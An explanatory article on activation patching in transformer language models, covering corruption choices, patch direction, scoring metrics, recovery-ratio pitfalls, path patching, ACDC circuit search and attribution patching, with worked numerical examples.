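# Finding the layers behind a transformer's behaviour with activation patching, and how far to trust the best site

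## What activation patching is

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and inserts them into a run on a different input. If the output of the second run moves towards that of the first, the inserted activations carried information the behaviour depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained models compute their outputs. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) treats these names as synonyms, although each was introduced with its own variant of the method.

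Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model receives text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. Researchers usually try patches at every layer, or at every component of one type, and report the place with the largest effect. That effect tends to be overstated when the same data are used to choose the place and to measure its effect. This section first explains how a single patch works.

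### The parts of a transformer

A transformer holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for every token of its input. At the start the vector encodes only the token and its position in the text. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

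$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is the output of the layer's attention block, and MLP is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which takes as input the stream after the attention output is added ($h'_\ell$). The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the input vector plus all earlier attention and MLP outputs.

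An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each token position, a head compares that position with the others, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, takes a weighted average of information from those positions and adds it to the stream. In the GPT family, a head can use only the current position and earlier ones. The MLP block applies the same calculation to each position separately. Information about one word can therefore reach another word's position only through the heads, which explains many of the results of patching experiments.

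A site is any place in the network where a researcher can replace an activation, such as the residual stream after a given layer at one token position, the output of one head, or the output of one MLP block. Even a small model has many sites. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a 14-token prompt gives 168 residual-stream sites and 2,016 sites for the output of a single head at a single position.

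### One patch, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task, partly because its single-token answer is easy to score.

A common score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this form, and the correct name scored higher than the other name in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. The lower figure probably reflects a stricter test, since the correct name can score higher than the other name but lower than some third word.

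A patch on this prompt goes as follows. The logit differences are round numbers for illustration.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and saves its activations. The logit difference is 3.5, in favour of "Mary".
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", a corruption that Zhang and Nanda use, and runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now "John" is the sensible answer. The logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", is −3.5.
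3. **Copying the activation.** The researcher picks a site, say the residual stream after layer 6 at the tenth token, where the second name stands. The model runs on the corrupted prompt again, and when the computation reaches that site, the researcher's code overwrites the vector there with the one from the clean run. The clean run is the donor.
4. **Recomputation downstream.** From there the model computes as usual. Later layers at the tenth position read the new vector, and heads at later positions can pick up information from it. Nothing upstream changes.
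5. **Comparing the output.** Suppose the patched run ends with a logit difference of 1.4. The patch has moved the output by 4.9 out of a possible 7, so it has closed 0.7 of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run. This share is the recovery.

Some results of such a patch follow from the architecture alone, so they are not discoveries about the model. The first nine tokens of the two prompts are identical, and attention heads use only the current and earlier positions, so the activations at those nine positions are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. Patching the input vector at the tenth position, before the first layer, turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, which gives a complete recovery of 1. Patching the last layer's vector at the last token also gives a recovery of 1, because the model computes its output from that vector.

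What happens in between depends on the trained model. According to Wang and colleagues, some heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and mark the name as a repeat. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) carry that signal to the last token. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend mainly to "Mary", the name that isn't repeated, and copy it to the output. If this is right, patching the stream at the second "John" should work well in the early layers and lose its effect after layer 8, when the signal has moved to the last token. Patching the stream at the last token should start to work at about the same depth.

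### Why a patch is causal evidence

An older way to study activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations at a site. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that site, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a tiny network showing that a probe can succeed on a unit that has no effect on the output. The network adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the third number, and a third holds the sum of all three, which the output copies. A probe on the first unit reads the partial sum correctly every time. But if you run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and replace that unit's value (3) with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6 (9), the output stays at 6. If the network had used the partial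 sum to compute the total, the output would have changed to 9 + 3 = 12.

Trained networks show the same split between what a probe can read and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. Middle-layer activations at the objects influenced the count, although a probe could read it from them only weakly. Final-layer activations at the objects gave a probe an accurate count but had no influence on the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activations down into features and switched some of them off. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output much more than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

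Probes are sometimes right about this. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that a probe with a suitable penalty on large weights finds nearly the same directions in activation space as a method that fits directions to the results of interventions, though it took interventions to establish this.

Activation patching allows a causal comparison that is impossible in most sciences. In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so researchers have to compare groups. But a researcher can run a language model on the same sentence under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The corrupted and patched runs use the same prompt and weights and differ only in the replaced activation, so the replacement must have caused any difference in the output. However, Zhao (2026) warns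 in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the patched site may not be the only cause when a patch succeeds, and may still matter when a patch fails, because a second pathway may have the same effect.

### Where the method came from

Vig and colleagues took the idea from mediation analysis, which separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate step. For example, a drug may cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may also affect the outcome. In a language model, the intermediate step is a neuron or an attention head.

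They studied gender bias. The model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", and 13.1 times after "The man said that". To measure how much of such a change passes through one component, they kept the nurse sentence and set only that component to the value it takes in the man sentence. For attention heads, they used a related set of sentences about pronouns and found that intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

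Geiger and colleagues used the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention, but started with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network carries out, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". They used swaps to test whether a given site plays the role of a given variable in that algorithm. The swap has to produce the output the algorithm predicts, which is stricter than requiring only that the output change.

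Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model retrieves facts. Their experiment is an example of a sweep, in which the researcher patches each candidate site in turn and scores it. They collected 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. One of their illustrations is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle".

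For the corrupted run, they kept the words but added strong random noise to the input vectors of the subject, here "The Space Needle". They used ten draws of noise per prompt. The average probability of the correct word fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored one clean residual-stream vector at a time, at each layer and position, and recorded how much the probability recovered.

Restoring a vector had the largest effect in two regions: the last layers at the last token, which is unsurprising because the output comes from there, and the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The effect in the middle layers peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single vector raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the 18.6-point total drop that Meng and colleagues report. Restoring single MLP or attention outputs had almost no effect, so they restored runs of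 ten neighbouring layers at once. At the subject's last token, this raised the probability by up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs, and they concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts.

The size of the main peak is somewhat uncertain. In their appendix, Meng and colleagues report that restoring the single vector at this site raises the probability by only 6.5 points, to 15.0%. They give the same 15.0% for the MLP outputs, where it fits the 6.6 points in the main text, so the figure for the single vector may be a mistake.

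The sweep is now more a part of the field's history than a guide to practice. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, and the use of noise turned out to affect the results. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP part of the experiment, swapping in a different subject instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 no longer stood out.

### From single prompts to averages

Every figure in that sweep is an average over prompts. A site that restores the answer on one prompt may do little on another, so Barez and colleagues define a site's effect as its mean effect across the prompts that elicit the behaviour. They ask researchers to report that mean with an estimate of its uncertainty.

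Suppose a researcher patches one site on nine prompts and obtains recoveries of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The sample mean is their average, 0.40. The standard deviation measures how far individual recoveries typically lie from that mean. To calculate it, the researcher squares the nine distances from the mean, adds them, divides by eight (one less than the number of prompts) and takes the square root, which gives 0.19.

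The standard error measures how far the mean of nine prompts typically falls from the true average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, here 0.19 / 3, or about 0.06. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error. If the researcher repeated the experiment many times with fresh prompts, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true average. In large samples the interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the mean. With only nine prompts the multiplier is 2.3, and the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.55.

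With 900 prompts and the same standard deviation of 0.19, the interval would shrink to between 0.39 and 0.41. Extra prompts make the average more precise, but they don't reduce the variation between prompts. Even with a narrow interval around 0.40, patching the site could have almost no effect on some prompts and almost the full effect on others.

These formulas also assume that the prompts are drawn independently from the population of interest. Meng and colleagues made ten noise draws for each prompt, which makes that prompt's score less variable, but the sample size is still 1,000 prompts rather than 10,000. Wang and colleagues generated all their sentences from 15 templates, and sentences from the same template may be so similar that the usual standard error is too small for claims about wording in general.

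A sweep identifies which site matters most and how large its effect is. In the Meng experiment, the site is layer 15 at the subject's last token, and the effect is 8.7 points. The evidence can be good for one of these findings and poor for the other. If the 15.0% in the appendix were right, the location would be the same, but the effect would be a quarter smaller. Conversely, two neighbouring layers with mean recoveries of 0.40 and 0.41 may both have narrow confidence intervals, which leave little doubt about the size of the effect, yet a new set of prompts could still reverse their order.

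## Choosing the corrupted prompt, the direction of the patch and the score

In the Mary and John example, the researcher corrupted the prompt by changing one name, copied an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and scored the result by logit difference. Other researchers make different choices, which can change both the best site and the size of its effect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the methods of seven earlier studies and finds that no two were the same.

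### Ways to corrupt a run

A patch can only reveal sites that handle something that differs between the two runs, so the corruption determines what question the experiment asks.

Meng and colleagues added **Gaussian noise** to the input vectors of the key tokens, then tested where restoring clean information about those tokens could bring the answer back. Noise needs no second prompt, so it works on almost any sentence. However, such vectors don't occur in training, so the model's later layers may behave abnormally.

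**Swapping a key token** turns "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". Both prompts are ordinary text and differ only in the landmark. Sites that encode only that the text is English, or that a place name should follow, have similar values in both runs, so patching them has little effect. Patching therefore tests which sites carry the difference between the two landmarks.

The result also depends on which token the researcher swaps. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, corrupts the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" by changing "apple" to "ada" to target sites that process the word, or "a" to "p" to target sites that process the letter. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of token had a large effect on the Mary and John task. When they changed the second "John", they detected only one of the three heads that copy the name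 to the output. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they detected all three, but none of the four heads that carry the signal about the repeated name. This is presumably because "Mary" no longer appears in that corrupted prompt, so only a head that supplies the name itself can restore it.

**Zero and mean replacement** need no corrupted prompt. The researcher runs the clean prompt and overwrites a site with zeros, or with its average activation over many prompts. Zeros show the effect of removing the component's whole contribution. The average removes only what is specific to the prompt and keeps what all the prompts have in common.

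Miller and colleagues show the difference in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems irrelevant. Replacing the activation with zeros erases the positions, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, but only the test with zeros treats tracking positions as part of the task.

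Li and Janson point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing an activation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information the model needed, and it may also insert a value that misleads later layers. To separate the two, they searched for the constant value that damages the output least. A constant contains no information about the prompt, so any damage beyond this minimum must come from a misleading value. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros for the median component, and 33.0% as much as the average activation. Most of a component's apparent importance under zero replacement was therefore typically an artefact of the zeros. The best constant did 88.9% as much damage as activations from a matched prompt with different names. This supports token swaps, although a matched prompt shares most of its words with the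 original and so doesn't remove all information.

### Clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, while noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see which patches disrupt the behaviour. The two methods can give different sites.

Suppose two components, A and B, are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the corrupted run, and the behaviour appears when the output is 1. In an AND case the output is 1 only if both are on. In an OR case one is enough. A researcher patches A alone:

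| Patch on A | State of A and B | Output if AND | Output if OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising (output starts at 0) | A on, B off | 0, no effect | 1, full effect |
| Noising (output starts at 1) | A off, B on | 0, full effect | 1, no effect |

Patching B alone gives the same results. A denoising sweep would therefore miss both components in the AND case, and a noising sweep would miss both in the OR case. Roughly, denoising tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score responses during training, describes both methods this way.

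Such cases occur in trained models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for circuits, meaning sets of connected components that carry out a task. They labelled connections that only noising found as AND, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that both found as additive. When they removed connections into the same component, removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. On the Mary and John task, the OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, which suggests that these components back each other up. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss these backups.

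The direction of the patch matters less when effects add up, as many do. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) paired heads that carry the repeated-name signal with heads that copy the name. They tested whether replacing the first head's output changes the effect of patching the second. In the median run, it changed that effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. However, they set the second head's output by hand, so the first head could not influence it as it normally does.

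With a token swap, the direction of a patch depends partly on which answer is labelled correct. Copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt is denoising if the correct answer is "Paris" and noising if it is "Rome". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) therefore treats denoising both prompts of a pair as equivalent to denoising and noising one of them. It still reports the two directions separately, because the model may not represent the two answers symmetrically.

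### Three scores

**Logit difference** is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. A head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on it, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between two names. However, the difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit falls. In the Mary and John example, a patch that only disrupted the model and left both names with equal logits would move the score from −3.5 to 0, closing half of the gap without supplying any information about Mary. Checking the two answers separately helps to catch this, and *Temporal Preference Concepts* reports the log-probability of each alongside the logit difference. For answers of several tokens, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) sums the token log-probabilities within each answer and takes the difference between the two sums.

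**Probability** is the share that the model assigns to the right answer after converting logits into numbers that add up to one:

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{logit}(r)}}{\sum_v e^{\mathrm{logit}(v)}}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The same change in a logit can have very different effects on the probability. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, but from 50% to 88%. A site can therefore look important only because other components had already brought the answer into the range where its probability changes quickly.

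**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_{\mathrm{clean}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and a successful patch lowers it. It doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, but it counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task.

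### Recovery and its failures

Raw scores depend on the prompt, so researchers usually convert them to recovery:

$$R = \frac{s_{\mathrm{patched}} - s_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{s_{\mathrm{clean}} - s_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run, the patch closes 3.0 of the 6.0 gap, so the recovery is 0.5. Recovery is negative when the patch moves the score further from its clean value, and above 1 when the patch moves the score past that value.

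The formula becomes unreliable when the corruption barely changes the score, because the denominator is then close to zero. Take two prompts:

| | Gap (clean minus corrupted) | Change (patched minus corrupted) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The mean of the two ratios is 1.0, which suggests that the site fully restores the behaviour, but the ratio of the means is 3.3 / 6.2, or 0.53. Both average the same two recoveries, but the mean of ratios weights the prompts equally, while the ratio of means weights each prompt by its gap, so Prompt 1 gets 97% of the weight. If the second gap were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the mean of ratios would rise to 7.75 and the ratio of means to only 0.55. If the corruption raised the score, the gap would be negative, and a helpful patch would get a negative recovery.

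Miller and colleagues found this problem in real data when they re-examined the circuit for the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues had replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and calculated that 87% of the logit difference remained, using a ratio of means. Averaging each prompt's percentage instead gave much higher figures, and a few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent.

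A small denominator can also create a peak in a sweep. Zhang and Nanda tested a score, taken from earlier work on arithmetic, that divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. That probability is usually tiny after a token swap, so dividing by it magnified the differences between layers and produced an extremely sharp peak.

One common fix is to clip each recovery to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, this turns 1.5 into 1 and gives a mean of 0.75. Clipping stops extreme values from dominating the average, but it also biases it. Suppose a useless site gives recoveries of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on four prompts. Their mean is 0, but clipping raises it to 0.075. Clipping also lowers the average of a strong site whose recoveries sometimes exceed 1, and both errors shrink the difference between the averages of strong and useless sites.

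Negative values are worth keeping, as the unclipped results in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025) show. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues patched two layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, while it predicted the next symbol in a random two-symbol sequence. Patching in the full clean activations gave recoveries of 0.887 and 0.928, while random vectors gave −0.014 and −0.027. The random results are compatible with no effect, and clipping would have made them look slightly positive.

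Another repair is to drop prompts with small gaps. In the example, this leaves only Prompt 1, with a recovery of 0.5. That is a reasonable average, but it describes only prompts on which the corruption has a large effect. Because the threshold determines which prompts are included, the researcher should set it before seeing any patched results and report how many prompts it excludes.

Other studies guard against a denominator close to zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a ratio only if the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids the division in its main results by counting how often the patched model ranks the right text above the wrong one. That score is stable, but it misses any change too small to reverse a ranking. The problem rarely arises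 when the gaps are large, as in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), where they average 10 to 13 logits.

### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

Zhang and Nanda carried out the first systematic study of these choices in 2023. They tested factual recall on 145 pairs of prompts, mainly in GPT-2 XL, with checks in GPT-2 large and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In GPT-2 small, they tested the Mary and John task on 500 prompts and the completion of a range of years on 300. They also tested arithmetic in GPT-J and the completion of Python documentation in a four-layer model. They used only denoising patches.

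Neither corrupting the prompt with noise nor swapping its tokens consistently gives the larger peak. On factual recall, the peak at the subject's last token was two to five times higher with noise than with a swap. On addition and subtraction, swaps gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same peaks.

For the Mary and John task, they corrupted the second name, patched every head in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. They found these heads, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9:

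| Corruption | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
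| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Only heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 appear in every row. Every detected head belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but all six combinations miss 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three heads that copy the name. Noise also makes head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues found that this head helps the model detect the repeated name.

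Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal workings as well as removing information, and they offer evidence that they call tentative. On clean prompts, the name-copying heads give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. A swap keeps this pattern and exchanges the names, but under noise the heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the heads that carry the repeated-name signal gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap and 0.49 after noise.

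In the year task, the model has to continue a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. With probability as the score, patching detected three heads using swaps and seven using noise, and only two heads were on both lists.

*Probability against logit difference.* In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers and calculated the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to that at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping tokens, the ratio was 4.33 with probability as the score and 1.22 with logit difference. When they used noise instead, it was 1.74 and 0.77. So with noise, the last token seems to matter more if the score is probability, but the middle tokens seem to matter more if it is logit difference.

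Probability can also hide harmful components because it cannot fall below zero, a limit that logit difference doesn't have. Head 11.10 lowers the logit of the right name, but after a swap that name has an average probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower it by more than that, and the threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. The head scored −0.022, so it went undetected.

Meng and colleagues restored windows of neighbouring layers together. To test how this affects the results, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a whole window with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers alone. The two would match if the effects added up. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the window's peak was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. One possible reason is that the layers work together, as in the AND case, so restoring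 any one of them achieves little. A peak from a window is therefore evidence about the whole window, not about the layer at its centre.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps where possible, logit difference as the score, and single layers before windows.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Li and Janson confirmed that noise distorts the results, but in their experiment it flattened the peak. They repeated fact tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's input vectors with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. On held-out prompts, the constant lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 8.7%, and noise lowered it to 12.3%. When they restored windows of five attention layers at the last token, the highest recovery was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery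 was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The higher peak may come partly from the method, since Li and Janson chose the constant to keep the restored output close to the clean one, but that would not explain the constant's lower values in the middle layers.

Miller and colleagues question whether any single method is best. When they tested the Mary and John circuit by replacing whole heads, its median score was near the original 87%, but when they cut individual connections instead, it rose to well over 100%. They conclude that a circuit can only be called optimal for a stated method and score, because the method partly defines the task. Zhang and Nanda's advice still holds as a default for comparing two answers, but researchers still have to choose which question to ask.

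Three papers from 2026 show that practice is still mixed. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* uses logit difference, citing Zhang and Nanda's recommendation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* scores patches by the change in probability and patches in activations averaged over many clean runs. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, which studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, still corrupts its inputs with noise.

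### How the choices multiply

Each of these choices gives a researcher more results to pick from. Two corruptions, two directions, three scores and two ways of averaging make 24 versions of the same experiment, or 3,456 effects across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Many of these effects are closely related, so they aren't 3,456 independent chances of a striking result. But a researcher who tries several versions and reports the one with the clearest peak adds to selection bias by selecting the method as well as the site. Kadu and colleagues ask researchers to record whether they fixed their decision criteria before or after looking at the data. Recording the same for the corruption, direction, score and averaging rule would let readers check whether the reported version was the only one planned or was picked from the 24 for its results.

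## Searching layers, heads and paths for the sites that matter

After choosing the corruption, the patching direction and the score, a researcher still has to decide which sites to patch. Most searches start with whole layers and then look inside the layers that matter. The counts below are for a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and a 14-token prompt like the Mary and John sentence.

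### Sweeps over layers, positions and components

A layer sweep patches the residual stream at one token position after each layer in turn and averages the recoveries over prompts. For a 32-layer model, this takes 32 patched runs plus the clean and corrupted ones, or 34 forward passes per pair of prompts. At the last token, the final layer always has a recovery of 1, so the highest score is uninformative. The depth at which the curve rises shows where the information arrives, but not which component moved it there.

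A layer-by-position sweep repeats the test at every token in every layer, which gives 32 × 14 = 448 sites. The Mary and John prompts share their first nine tokens, so only the 160 sites at the last five tokens are worth testing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, covering every layer and a few chosen tokens. In one test, they looked for the vector that holds the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The results depended on the choice of layer. Swapping the whole vector in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, produced the predicted answer 74% of the time at the best layer and 43% on average across layers.

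A component sweep patches the output of each head and each MLP block. The example model has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks, so there are 1,056 candidates, or 14,784 if the researcher tests every position separately.

### Path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it, so the score reflects all of the head's routes to the output. Path patching isolates the route from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced it for the Mary and John task, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. The original version has three stages:

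1. Run the original prompt and an altered one, in which three random names replace the names, and save the activations of both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, recompute the MLP blocks, and save the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, and let everything after it compute as usual.

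Because the other heads cannot change in the second stage, no influence reaches the receiver through them. Routes through MLP blocks still count as direct.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, which was their first receiver. Patching the paths to it from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, while patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then took the queries of the first three heads as receivers (a query is the vector that determines where a head attends) and found the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that carry the repeated-name signal. They continued this way back to the early layers.

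In the example model, testing the direct path from each head to the output takes 1,024 patched runs, because the third stage is unnecessary when the receiver is the output. There are 1,523,712 paths from one head to the query, key or value input of a later head, and testing each takes two runs. Working backwards avoids testing most of them, but if a researcher overlooks a head at one step, the search also misses the heads that act only through it.

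### Automated edge search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this process with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which an edge connects the output of one component to an input of a later one:

1. Start with the full graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
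2. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the reduced graph's output.
3. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue until every component has had its turn.

With a threshold of 0.01, the search deletes an edge if removing it raises the divergence from 0.200 to 0.206, but keeps a later edge if removing it would raise the divergence from 0.206 to 0.231. The threshold applies to each deletion separately, so many small rises can add up to a large one.

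The order in which edges are tested can decide which ones are kept. In an OR case, where either of two edges is enough, deleting the first does no harm, but the second then becomes essential, so the edge tested last is kept. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that repeated ACDC runs on one task gave different sets of edges that did the same job.

On the task of continuing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit. The algorithm did worse on other tasks. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference on the Mary and John task, it missed the heads that lower the right answer's score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny models compiled from known programs, it performed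 poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

The number of edges grows quickly with the size of the model. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each of these can read from the token embedding and from every component in earlier layers. Counting in this way gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small and 1,592,881 for the example model. ACDC needs about one forward pass for each:

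| Search | Candidates | Forward passes per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Layers at one position | 32 | 34 |
| Layers at 14 positions | 448 | 450 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | 1,056 | 1,058 |
| Heads and MLP blocks at 14 positions | 14,784 | 14,786 |
| Direct paths from heads to the output | 1,024 | 1,026 |
| All edges (ACDC) | 1,592,881 | 1,592,883 |

Averaging over 100 pairs of prompts multiplies the last column by 100, which brings ACDC to 159 million passes.

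### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $M(a)$ be the score as a function of the activation $a$ at one site, with the rest of the input fixed. The donor's activation is $a + \delta$, so the true effect of the patch is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \ldots$$

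where $\nabla M$ is the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each number in the activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the gradient times the activation difference. If an activation has two numbers, the gradient is (0.5, −1.0) and the difference is (2.0, 0.4), the estimated effect is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient at every site. The search therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many sites there are, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains. The same approach can score edges.

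The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly between the two activations. It fails when the change is nonlinear, and attention can make it sharply so. A head turns its attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which flattens out when one token gets nearly all the weight. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's attention score is higher by 6, which gives it a weight of 0.998. In the donor run its attention score is lower by 6, and its weight is 0.002. The true change in weight is −0.995, but the slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the estimate is only −12 × 0.0025, or −0.03.

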